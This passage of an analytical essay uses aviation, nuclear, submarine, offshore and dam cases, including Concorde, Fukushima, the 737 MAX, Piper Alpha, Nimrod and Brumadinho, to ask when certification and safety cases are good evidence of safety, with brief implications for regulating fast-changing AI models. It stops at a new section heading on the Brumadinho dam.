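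The industry also learns less thoroughly than Downer's account implies. IATA examined investigations from 2019 to 2023 and found that countries had completed only 63% of accident reports in line with their treaty obligations. The figure was 19% for Africa and 81% for the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries.

Design approval cannot explain the whole safety record either, because airlines flying similar certified aircraft have very different accident rates. Between 2021 and 2025, African airlines had 5.37 jet accidents per million flights, while airlines in North Asia, a region dominated by China, had 0.14. The African rate is based on only about three accidents a year, but the gap is too large to be luck. Differences in maintenance, training, airports and local oversight presumably all contribute.

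Audits of airlines may also help. IATA runs its own audit programme, and in 2025 the airlines on its register had 0.98 accidents per million flights, against 2.55 for the others. Part of this gap is due to aircraft type, because unaudited airlines mainly fly turboprops, according to IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), and turboprops had four times as many accidents per flight as jets that year. A difference remains when the aircraft are of the same type. Over five years, IATA's members, nearly all of them audited, had 0.78 jet accidents per million flights, against 0.98 for all airlines, and 1.16 turboprop accidents per million flights, against 3.70. However, well-run airlines may simply be more likely to join.

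### How much one Concorde crash can prove

If Downer is right, an aircraft that breaks with the usual design should be less reliable than its certificate suggests. His example is Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, which cruised at more than twice the speed of today's airliners. It needed an unusual wing, heat-resistant alloys and a nose that moved so the pilots could see the runway. Fourteen entered service from 1976, and one crashed after taking off from Paris in July 2000, killing everyone aboard. Phillips (2000), in the Washington Post, observed that this one crash had statistically turned Concorde from the safest aircraft in the world into the most dangerous.

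Downer estimates that Concorde made about 50,000 flights and concludes that it was about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. One crash in 50,000 flights is 20 per million, but a rate based on one event is extremely uncertain. If crashes occur independently at a constant average rate, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.5 to 110 per million. The hull-loss rate in Boeing's 2004 edition implies about 88,000 flights, which would give an interval of about 0.3 to 63 per million.

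| Aircraft, up to 2003 | Hull losses per million flights |
|---|---|
| Concorde, using Downer's number of flights | 20 (95% range 0.5 to 110) |
| Concorde, using Boeing's number of flights | 11 (95% range 0.3 to 63) |
| Early wide-body jets, such as the first Boeing 747s | 0.75 to 2.45, depending on type |
| All jets in Boeing's count | 1.65 |

Both of Concorde's ranges include the ordinary rates. An aircraft as safe as the average jet would have had about a one in seven chance of crashing at least once in 88,000 flights. An aircraft with ten times the crash rate would have been more likely to crash exactly once, but by a factor of less than three. The crash is therefore weak evidence for Downer's conclusion, and it cannot establish that Concorde was ten times less reliable.

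Concorde's perfect safety record before the crash was weak evidence too. Its fleet made fewer flights in 27 years than the world's airlines make in a day. An expert quoted in *Aircraft Safety Statistics* added that it had special maintenance and the best crews, so its safety may have owed more to the people than to the design.

The investigation of the Concorde crash is more informative than the aircraft's crash rate. The French air accident investigation bureau (BEA) reports in *Concorde Recommendations* (2022) that a tyre disintegrated during take-off, probably after running over a piece of metal. The resulting damage brought the aircraft down less than 90 seconds later. BEA found that the tests used to certify tyres were inadequate and that some of Concorde's systems malfunctioned more often than those on other aircraft. It described in-service experience with Concorde as "particularly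 limited".

This supports Downer's view that engineers knew less about Concorde than about other airliners. But burst tyres had also seriously damaged other aircraft, so the weakness in the tyre tests was not limited to radical designs.

### Counting meltdowns

Downer is more concerned about nuclear reactors. In 2011 there were only about 400 in commercial operation, and they differed far more than airliners do. Some use ordinary water under pressure, others let the water boil, and others use heavy water or gas. Each type has gone through several generations, and builders adapt individual plants to local earthquake and flood risks. One reactor's record is therefore little help in predicting another's. Downer thinks nuclear regulators must actually predict reliability from tests and models, which aviation regulators only appear to do.

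He cites one estimate that reactors have melted down about once every 3,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and another of between once every 1,300 and once every 3,600. An influential US government study had predicted in 1975 that the rate would be about once every 20,000. With 400 reactors running, a rate of once every 3,000 reactor-years means a meltdown every seven or eight years, and a rate of once every 20,000 means one every 50 years.

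The size of this discrepancy depends on whether we count meltdowns or accidents. By 2011, commercial reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years and had five meltdowns in three accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. If the five meltdowns were independent, the 95% range for the rate would be about one per 1,200 to one per 9,000 reactor-years, which rules out the 1975 prediction. But the three at Fukushima shared a cause. Counting accidents instead gives a range of about one per 1,700 to one per 23,000 reactor-years, which just includes the prediction. The record therefore suggests, but does not quite prove, that the prediction was too optimistic.

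Designers of some newer reactors claim less than one meltdown per million reactor-years. Nobody can refute this claim from the record of older plants, and it will take a very long time to confirm it from the record of the newer ones.

After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed that those designs had little bearing on the safety of other plants. Downer replies that if an accident at a different kind of plant is irrelevant, so are the years in which different kinds of plant ran safely. This seems right, and it leaves defenders of a new design with little evidence except the disputed calculations.

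### What went wrong at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The running reactors shut down as intended, and diesel generators started to run the cooling pumps. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the plant. Its owner, TEPCO, had prepared for a tsunami of less than six metres.

Each reactor had more than one backup generator, so losing them all seemed very unlikely. But most of the generators, and much of the equipment that distributed their power, stood low enough for the same flood to reach them, and the result was a common-cause failure. Cooling stopped, and three reactor cores melted. One air-cooled generator higher up kept working, and staff used it to save two other reactors.

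Downer cites the Fukushima accident as a case where tests and models misrepresented the world, because the safety assessments were wrong about tsunamis and about the independence of the generators. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from disasters, instead includes Fukushima among catastrophes whose hazards people knew about beforehand but did not act on, for social, political and economic reasons.

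Good evidence supports this second view. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible, and managers asked for further study instead of building defences. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the epicentre and met a wave of similar height. Its owner had built it almost 15 metres above the sea, and it shut down safely.

If the hazard was known, Fukushima does not show that reactor risks are impossible to assess, and a stronger regulator could have made TEPCO act on its own calculation. But the official figure for the risk of a meltdown was still wrong, because it left out the chance that managers would put off dealing with an alarming result.

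Downer concludes that governments should prepare for their assessments to be wrong. A 1957 US study examined the effects of a major reactor accident, but after the 1975 study, officials treated such accidents as too improbable to plan for. US evacuation plans dealt with small leaks, and at the time of Fukushima the regulator's fallout models reached only 50 miles. Operators also commonly put several reactors on one site, where an accident at one can endanger the rest. Governments can fix these problems without first settling how likely a meltdown is.

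### Who pays for a failure

Airlines and reactor operators also face different incentives. An airliner crash usually kills at most a few hundred people, and insurers can cover the claims. The airline and the manufacturer usually stay in business but may lose customers, as the DC-10's maker did.

A nuclear accident can cost more than the plant's owner is worth. US law caps what nuclear operators have to pay. Japanese law set no cap, but the government estimated the cost of Fukushima at more than 20 trillion yen, far more than the plant's operator, TEPCO, could pay. The government took control of the company in 2012. Unlimited liability does little to deter a company that a much smaller accident would ruin.

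Downer himself gives incentives and company culture a large role in airliner safety. In his essay on the missing door plug, he argues that outsiders could never fully legislate or audit the practices that made airliners safe. For example, a regulator can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a "light modification" of an old one, but cannot define exactly what counts as a light modification. Safety therefore also depended on managers who would spend money on caution when no rule required it. If he is right, some of the credit for the safety record belongs to the companies rather than to certification, and a company may become less careful without any visible change in its certification, as the 737 MAX crashes suggest.

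Downer (2024) concludes in *Rational Accidents* that understanding why airliners don't crash should make people doubt the safety of other supposedly ultra-reliable technologies. But two American programmes seem to have improved safety without anything like the airlines' experience, which suggests that this conclusion is too pessimistic.

### Nuclear peer review

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades confidential but shows them to the companies' chief executives, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because the companies knew that another meltdown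 anywhere could put them all out of business.

INPO also avoids part of the problem of varied designs. A lesson about a particular pipe may apply to only a few reactors, but lessons about training, maintenance and shift handovers apply to nearly all of them. Around 1980 a typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. The government tightened its own rules during the same period, so it is hard to say how much of this drop INPO caused.

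No US power reactor has melted down since 1979, a record of roughly 4,500 reactor-years. By the testing formula, that supports only a claim of fewer than one meltdown per 1,500 reactor-years. The industry has also had at least one serious near miss. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO's visitors nor the government's inspectors had caught it.

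### Submarines that must not flood

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is a harder case for critics of formal compliance because it depends on the kind of paperwork they distrust. The Navy started it later in 1963, after the submarine *Thresher* sank that April with 129 people aboard. The Navy's leading explanation was that a pipe joint had failed and let in seawater, and that the crew could not then empty the ballast tanks fast enough to surface.

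The Navy's submarine safety program covers only the parts that keep water out and those that let a flooding submarine recover. For these, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", meaning records of measurements or tests that someone else can verify. Builders must be able to trace critical parts back to their material. The manager responsible for cost and schedule cannot approve an exception unless a separate technical authority agrees. Auditors check the submarine and its records before it goes to sea, and it cannot dive without certification.

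Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one at sea, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. At the old rate it would have lost about 20. This record is much stronger statistical evidence than a single Concorde crash, but many of the earlier losses involved primitive boats, and submarines would probably have become safer even without the programme.

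SUBSAFE also had an easier task than a reactor or airliner regulator. Everyone already knew that flooding was the danger, so the programme only had to make people deal with it reliably. Its certificate does not cover other hazards, such as fire. In 2012 a shipyard worker started a fire aboard the submarine *Miami* in dry dock, and the Navy scrapped the vessel. The programme shows that strict compliance can control a known, narrowly defined danger for decades, provided that nobody under schedule pressure can waive the rules.

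### When a certificate has been good evidence

Certification has tracked real safety best where most of the following conditions held. The last column describes a technology that its makers replace with a substantially different version roughly every year.

| Condition | Airliners | Power reactors | US submarines (flooding only) | Fast-changing technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New versions closely resemble old ones | Yes | Only partly | Largely | No |
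| There is enough use to check the claim | Yes, for the whole aircraft | No | Partly | Rarely, before the next version |
| Society can survive the failures it learns from | Yes | Only the smaller ones | Yes | Depends on the worst case |
| Reviewers can stop the product's use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the law or a contract allows it |
| Those in charge bear much of the loss | Mostly | Only up to a point | Yes, since the Navy loses its own crew | Not if the harm exceeds what they can pay |

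A government can pass a law that creates the power to stop a product, and it can make manufacturers bear more of the losses by requiring insurance, but it can't create a service record by law. If developers replace a system before anyone has used it for long, as AI companies now do with their models, each certificate rests mainly on tests and on the judgement of people with little experience of that version. Heavy use can build up experience quickly, but that experience helps only if the next version fails in similar ways.

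Regulators of a fast-changing technology can still copy SUBSAFE by choosing a few known dangers, setting limits that others can verify, and letting someone who isn't responsible for the schedule make the final decision. To get the assurance that airliners have, they would also have to slow the technology down, as the airline industry accepted when it waited decades for lighter materials.

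## Accident inquiries into systems that official review had approved

Accident investigators can often get evidence that sociologists cannot. Congressional staff obtained about 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). With such evidence, investigators can trace how a dangerous design passed review. They can usually tell whether the failure lay in the rule, the checking, or the power to act on what the checkers found.

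Accident investigators can't tell how often official approval fails, because they study only the systems that failed. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that engineers raise serious doubts about 200 of every 1,000 new systems, that two of those 200 later cause a disaster, and that none of the other 800 do. Investigators would find an ignored warning before every disaster, even though 99% of the systems that engineers warned about never caused one.

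Investigators also judge earlier decisions knowing that an accident followed. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known nineteenth-century war and asked how likely each possible outcome had been. People who had been told the outcome rated it as more likely than others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. After a crash, investigators may likewise find an email damning even if it seemed routine when it arrived.

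If a design meets every rule and then causes a crash, the crash shows that compliance does not guarantee safety, but not how common such designs are. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities criticised the approval of the MAX at length, but also credited certification with a major role in the safety record of airliners.

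### How the 737 MAX got its software

In 2011 Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient rival to the 737. Boeing thought it had no time to develop a new aircraft, so it fitted larger engines to the 737. Because the 737 sits close to the ground, the engines had to go further forward and higher up. When the nose was already high, their thrust tended to push it higher still, which could lead to a stall. In one required test, a steep turn at high speed, pilots also felt the control column slacken when it should have resisted smoothly. Small metal vanes on the wings did not fix this, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

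MCAS relies on a measurement of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX has a sensor for this on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

The original version of MCAS activated only at high speed, when the aircraft was at a high angle of attack and turning or climbing hard enough to produce a strong G-force. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. Slow flight does not produce strong G-forces, so engineers dropped that condition. They also raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty sensor could now trigger MCAS, which could push the nose down again each time the pilots corrected it.

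Boeing had already used a system of the same name on a military refuelling tanker. The tanker's version had at least two sensors, acted only once per activation, had limited power, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the controls. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that the system's success on the tanker was sufficient evidence for the MAX. This illustrates the problem of relevance, because the tanker's record came from a system with safeguards that the airliner lacked.

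On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

There were also failures in maintenance and record-keeping at Lion Air. A mechanic had installed a refurbished sensor the day before the crash, and the photographs meant to prove the repair showed a different aircraft. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down as it later would on Flight 610, but a third pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches would cut power to the stabiliser. The captain left this out of the maintenance log, so the crew of Flight 610 did not learn of it. But the Ethiopian aircraft had no known technical problems, so it is hard to blame the accidents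 mainly on one airline's maintenance.

### A safety rating that depended on fast pilots

Aircraft engineers classify each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A catastrophic failure has to meet the one-in-a-billion target, and no single fault may cause it. So whether MCAS could rely on one sensor depended on how its failure was classified.

Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS as major in normal flight and hazardous in an extreme manoeuvre. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already knew, and respond within about four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's pilots took more than ten seconds and found the result catastrophic. An engineer asked colleagues whether they should raise the classification, since not all pilots would react quickly enough. Boeing kept the lower classification, and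 repeated the ten-second result in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018.

The four-second figure was consistent with FAA guidance, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review team found no studies to support that guidance. The NTSB found that Boeing's tests reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the other effects of a faulty sensor, which also shook the control column and set off false warnings about speed and altitude. The NTSB also compared the two fatal flights with the earlier Lion Air flight that landed safely. The three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

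If pilots do respond in four seconds, the classification is reasonable, and if the classification is right, one sensor is acceptable. A reviewer could have checked each step and found no mistake in the reasoning, because the mistake was in the premise about how quickly pilots respond. Ord and colleagues warned about safety arguments with this kind of flaw.

The Boeing crashes seem to fit Turner's description of disasters as failures of foresight better than Downer's idea of an epistemic accident, which requires the mistaken belief to have been well founded. Boeing had evidence against its belief about pilots in 2012, six years before the first crash, when one pilot responded slowly in a simulator. That result may have seemed less important then than it does in hindsight.

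### What the delegated reviewers knew

Boeing employees did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf, as is normal in aviation. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX. It had at first kept approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated these too, in December 2016 and January 2017, and certified the aircraft in March 2017.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced what these reviewers knew:

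- In June 2013, one of them agreed to a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system called speed trim. The minutes explain that presenting it as new might bring more certification work and more pilot training. Boeing wanted existing 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without training in a simulator.
- In December 2015, a reviewer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.
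- In June 2016, after a test pilot struggled against repeated activations, the same reviewer asked for further investigation. Another engineer wrote that MCAS would shut down if the sensor was faulty, which was wrong. A meeting then decided against a redesign, and its minutes noted "no real requirement violation".
- At least four reviewers prepared, approved or received the document with the ten-second result. The committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to.

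Information known to one part of the FAA also did not always reach another. On 30 March 2016, a few hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, and Boeing disputes part of its account. The company says it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS, described it as new, and disclosed that it now worked at low speeds. FAA staff also saw the new version during test flights. The Joint Authorities team partly supports Boeing, since it found that the FAA knew about MCAS. But the information reached separate groups in fragments, and nobody put them together. The FAA and Boeing wrote 88 papers on particular certification issues for the MAX, none specifically about MCAS.

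Downer argued that FAA staff can regulate by judging engineers when they can't judge every design. In this case, a good engineer asked the right questions, but the answers never left Boeing. Trusting the right engineers did not help because the FAA did not talk to them enough. The Joint Authorities team thought extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays involved. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had too few experienced engineers to stay involved, and the team heard of undue pressure on Boeing's reviewers.

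Even when FAA specialists objected to a design, they could not always stop it. At least 18 FAA officials thought the MAX's rudder cable was not adequately protected from debris if an engine burst, but senior managers overruled them. In another case, Boeing built about 40 sets of 787 wings without a layer of lightning protection before it had permission to remove it. The FAA's specialists rejected the change in February 2019, and their managers reversed the decision a week later. One FAA official told the committee that building the wings first had made the change harder to refuse. Neither dispute was related to the two crashes.

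The FAA's decision to let the MAX keep flying after the first crash mattered much more. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had the legal power to act sooner, but it waited while Boeing worked on the software and grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, later than the authorities in China, Europe and Canada.

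### Which rules Boeing broke

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed how it had certified MCAS. Its draft report found gaps in the information from Boeing but no rule violations. Other evidence is more mixed.

| What happened | Was it within the rules? |
|---|---|
| The FAA approved the MAX as a modified version of a 1967 design | Yes. The rule on modified designs did not require a fresh look at how everything in the aircraft worked together |
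| MCAS relied on one sensor | Yes, if the hazard classification was right |
| Boeing assumed that pilots would react within seconds | Yes, since FAA guidance allowed this |
| Boeing did not test MCAS together with the other alarms | Doubtful. The NTSB cited a rule that analysis must consider the warnings a crew receives |
| Boeing put most operating procedures in a manual that it could change without FAA approval | The regulation forbade it, but the FAA's guidance allowed it |
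| Boeing did not report the ten-second reaction | No specific rule covered this |
| Boeing misled FAA specialists who decided on pilot training | No |

The last entry comes from Boeing's January 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, in which it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only pilot who was tried.

The committee concluded that two fatal crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the regulatory system "fundamentally flawed". One case cannot prove that, especially as Boeing did not comply with every requirement. The evidence for particular gaps is much stronger. The rules did not address an important test result, and the guidance on pilots was poor, but the worst failure was in the checking. A reviewer who knew about the single sensor, the greater power and the ten-second test would have had good reason to refuse approval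 under the existing rule on single faults.

### How the United States changed delegation

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots, and to explain how that system might fail. The FAA may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will react. The FAA must also approve each company employee who reviews designs on the agency's behalf, and managers who interfere with these employees can be fined.

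The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and activates only once each time the angle becomes too high. Pilots must train for it in a simulator. An independent team of specialists evaluated the redesign, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). In 2024 the agency revised its rules for assessing the safety of airliner systems and required aircraft manufacturers to run safety management programmes.

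Congress kept delegation itself. The FAA renewed Boeing's authority in 2022 for three years instead of the usual five, and in 2025 for another three, until 2028. In 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganised its reviewers to protect them better, but that managers still had opportunities to retaliate against them. In 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual new MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. Since September 2025 Boeing and the FAA have issued these certificates in alternate weeks.

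The 2020 law required a modern crew-alerting system on any airliner certified after December 2022. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss this deadline, so Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

These changes directly address the failures on the MAX. A manufacturer that hid a system like MCAS would now break a specific law. But the law still relies on manufacturers to recognise which facts matter, and new airliner designs are so rare that it will take many years to see whether the checking has improved.

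### Piper Alpha and the move to safety cases

The Joint Authorities team wanted the FAA to assess whether an aircraft is safe as a whole, in addition to checking that it complies with each rule. British regulators had made a similar change to offshore safety regulation in the 1990s, after the deadliest accident ever on an offshore oil platform.

On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that another team had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. The explosion broke through walls designed to resist fire but not blast, and it wrecked the control room. The fire pumps would not start automatically, because staff had switched them to manual to protect divers in the water. Two connected platforms kept producing oil after their crews saw the fire. The disaster killed 167 people, many of whom died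 from smoke while they waited in the living quarters for instructions.

Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, reported in 1990 that government inspections were too superficial to be much use as a test of safety. An inspector had visited the platform only weeks before the accident. Cullen also thought the detailed regulations encouraged companies to comply with each requirement without examining the platform as a whole. Nobody had to work out what would happen if an explosion disabled several protections at once.

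Cullen recommended that the operator of every platform write a safety case and get the regulator to accept it. The operator knew its own platform best, so it should identify the main dangers and show, first to itself and then to the regulator, that it had controlled them. He kept some fixed requirements, including a refuge where people could survive until they could leave. On his recommendation, safety regulation also moved out of the energy department, which also promoted oil production. Regulations followed in 1992, and by late 1995 no platform in British waters could operate without an accepted safety case.

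A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. For example, an operator might claim that everyone in the living quarters can escape if gas catches fire elsewhere on the platform, and divide this into three smaller claims.

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The wall of the living quarters keeps out fire and smoke for 60 minutes | A furnace test of a wall panel |
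| Everyone can reach a lifeboat and leave within 30 minutes | Timed drills, some of them at night |
| Valves cut off the gas within five minutes | Records of monthly valve tests |

The argument rests on three claims: people need 30 minutes to leave, the wall protects them for 60, and the fire will soon run short of fuel. A reviewer can question the evidence, for example by asking whether staff knew about the drills beforehand, and can also ask whether the main claim would follow if all three were true. It would not if an explosion broke the wall before the fire started, as happened to the firewalls on Piper Alpha. An inspector with a checklist might only confirm that the wall had passed its furnace test. A good safety case makes such gaps easier to see, but someone still has to look for them.

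### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people aboard died. The official inquiry concluded that leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe. The pipes in that part of the aircraft could heat to 400 degrees, and designers had put them close to the fuel decades earlier. The crew could not reach the area where the fire began, and it had no automatic fire suppression.

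The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in 2002. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the Nimrod's design, did most of the work on the aircraft's safety case, and a ministry team finished it in 2005. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

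Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his conclusion that this assumption turned the safety case into a box-ticking exercise. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a later speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave added that nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write the safety case, and few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, with 40% of the hazards not properly resolved, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

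QinetiQ, the independent adviser, should have noticed the problems, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that it had supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports. Another Nimrod had suffered a burst hot-air duct in November 2004, while the ministry was still working on the safety case. This should have been a "wake up call", according to the inquiry's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

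The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* reports BAE's reply that the cause of the fire "will never finally be determined". Investigators did have to infer where the fuel came from. But the criticism of the safety case does not depend on exactly how the fire started, because the unresolved hazards had been documented before the accident.

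The checking failed here, not the rule. The rule required someone to identify the main dangers, and BAE had listed the fatal one. The ministry could have refused to accept the work. Independence and access are of little use if the reviewer does not do the work, and QinetiQ did not read the relevant documents it had a right to see. On the MAX, by contrast, delegated reviewers knew important facts that never reached the regulator.

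Cullen had heard similar complaints a few years earlier, when he led the inquiry into a 1999 train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London, which killed 31 people. Witnesses told him that outside consultants wrote safety cases for rail companies, and that auditors checked the paperwork but not what happened in practice. One former railway inspector said that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. By these accounts, safety cases had become a compliance exercise on the railways, although Cullen had recommended them offshore to move beyond mere compliance.

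Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly, but to make them shorter. He wanted the organisation that runs the equipment to write them, with help from the people who operate and repair it. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that writers would start from the dangers instead of assuming safety. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new independent authority for military aviation, as Haddon-Cave (2009) noted in a statement that December.

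### Leveson's objection and the reply

Nancy Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the task of showing a system is safe itself leads people to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it is not, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She wants engineers to begin by looking for ways the system could cause harm, and to do so early, while they can still change the design, because a safety case written at the end mostly defends decisions already made. She prefers programmes like the US Navy's SUBSAFE.

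The Nimrod fits her description well. Haddon-Cave made the same complaint when he called many military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West go further and say that AI developers have emptied the term "safety case" of its meaning. Their paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), discusses military uses in particular.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two computer scientists who defend safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a danger. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020) they propose that authors and reviewers search for "defeaters", reasons a claim or an argument might be wrong. They should record each defeater in the safety case, along with how they dealt with it. In the platform example, "an explosion could break the wall first" is a defeater. The operator would have to strengthen the wall, show that such an explosion is very unlikely,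 or withdraw the claim.

They also want authors to ask how well each piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Suppose a smoke-tight wall passes a visual inspection 99% of the time, but a leaky wall passes 90% of the time. If a reviewer starts out 50% confident that the wall is tight, a pass should raise this only to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90), or 52%. The operator could instead test the wall by filling the next room with smoke. This test would also produce a certificate for the file, but if a tight wall passes it 99% of the time and a leaky wall only 10%, a pass should raise the reviewer's confidence from 50% to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.10), or 91%.

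Finally, authors should state how confident they are and list their remaining doubts. This is sensible, but it is hard to express confidence in a whole argument as one number. In 2017, NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed methods for doing so. They showed that the methods could give implausible results and found little evidence that any of them would be trustworthy in practice.

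Bloomfield and Rushby answer much of Leveson's objection, because a search for defeaters is close to the hazard analysis she wants. The main remaining difference is who searches. An author whose company needs approval has a reason to stop early, so it would help to have someone who gains nothing from the approval do it instead. That person would still find only the defeaters someone can think of. Independence alone would not have saved the Nimrod either, because the fatal defeater was already on the list and the people in charge signed anyway.

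### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

The best evidence in favour comes from comparing offshore oil production in US and European waters. The US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster reported that, between 2004 and 2009, the offshore worker death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in US waters as in European waters. Many of the same companies operated in both. Britain and Norway made operators responsible for demonstrating safety, while US regulators relied more on detailed rules and inspections.

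Safety cases may not explain this large difference. European countries also had stronger worker representation and more expert regulators, and Norway did not use British-style safety cases. The figures mostly reflect accidents that kill one or a few people at a time, such as falls and crane failures. A company can become good at preventing these without reducing the risk of an explosion that destroys a platform.

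British waters have had no disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since the new rules took effect, but such disasters are so rare that this is weak evidence that the rules work. If platforms had run for, say, 2,000 platform-years before the change and 8,000 after it, and the risk had stayed constant, a single disaster would still have had a one in five chance of falling in the earlier period. Reported leaks of oil and gas are more common and therefore more informative. They fell considerably after the mid-1990s, but equipment improved over the same years and the industry ran its own campaign to reduce leaks, so researchers cannot easily separate the effect of the safety cases.

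## Accident inquiries into private certifiers

Government bodies, though poorly informed, made the final decisions on the 737 MAX and the Nimrod. For many dams, medical devices and building products, a private firm decides instead, and the company under review usually chooses and pays that firm. Inquiries and courts have examined several disasters that followed such certification, but successful certifications don't prompt inquiries.

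### The dam at Brumadinho

Dam I held tailings, the wet, ground-up rock left over from processing iron ore, at a mine near Brumadinho in south-eastern Brazil. Its builders used the upstream method, in which each new section of wall stands partly on tailings already behind the dam. This method is cheaper but riskier than others. The mining company Vale, which owned the dam, stopped adding tailings in 2016, when it was 86 metres high. On 25 January 2019 the dam's face collapsed in less than ten seconds, and nearly ten million cubic metres of mud poured over the mine's offices and canteen. The collapse killed 270 people and two unborn babies.

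Brazilian mine owners must send the regulator a specialist auditor's declaration that each dam is stable twice a year, and must stop operating any dam without one, according to iG's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026). Vale confirmed in its *Clarifications on the Dam I of the Córrego do Feijão Mine* that the Brazilian unit of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, issued declarations for Dam I on 13 June and 26 September 2018.

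Engineers measure the stability of a slope by its factor of safety, which is the strength of the material divided by the stress on it. A slope with a factor of 1.0 is on the point of failing. A slope with a calculated factor of 1.3 will stand even if engineers have overestimated its strength by almost 30%, but at 1.09 an overestimate of 9% is enough for it to fail.

The result also depends on the water in the tailings. When loose, wet tailings shift suddenly, the water cannot drain in time. It takes on load that the grains had carried, so the grains press less firmly against each other and slip. The solid mass then flows like a liquid. Engineers call this liquefaction and check for it with a separate "undrained" calculation.

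### From 1.3 to 1.05

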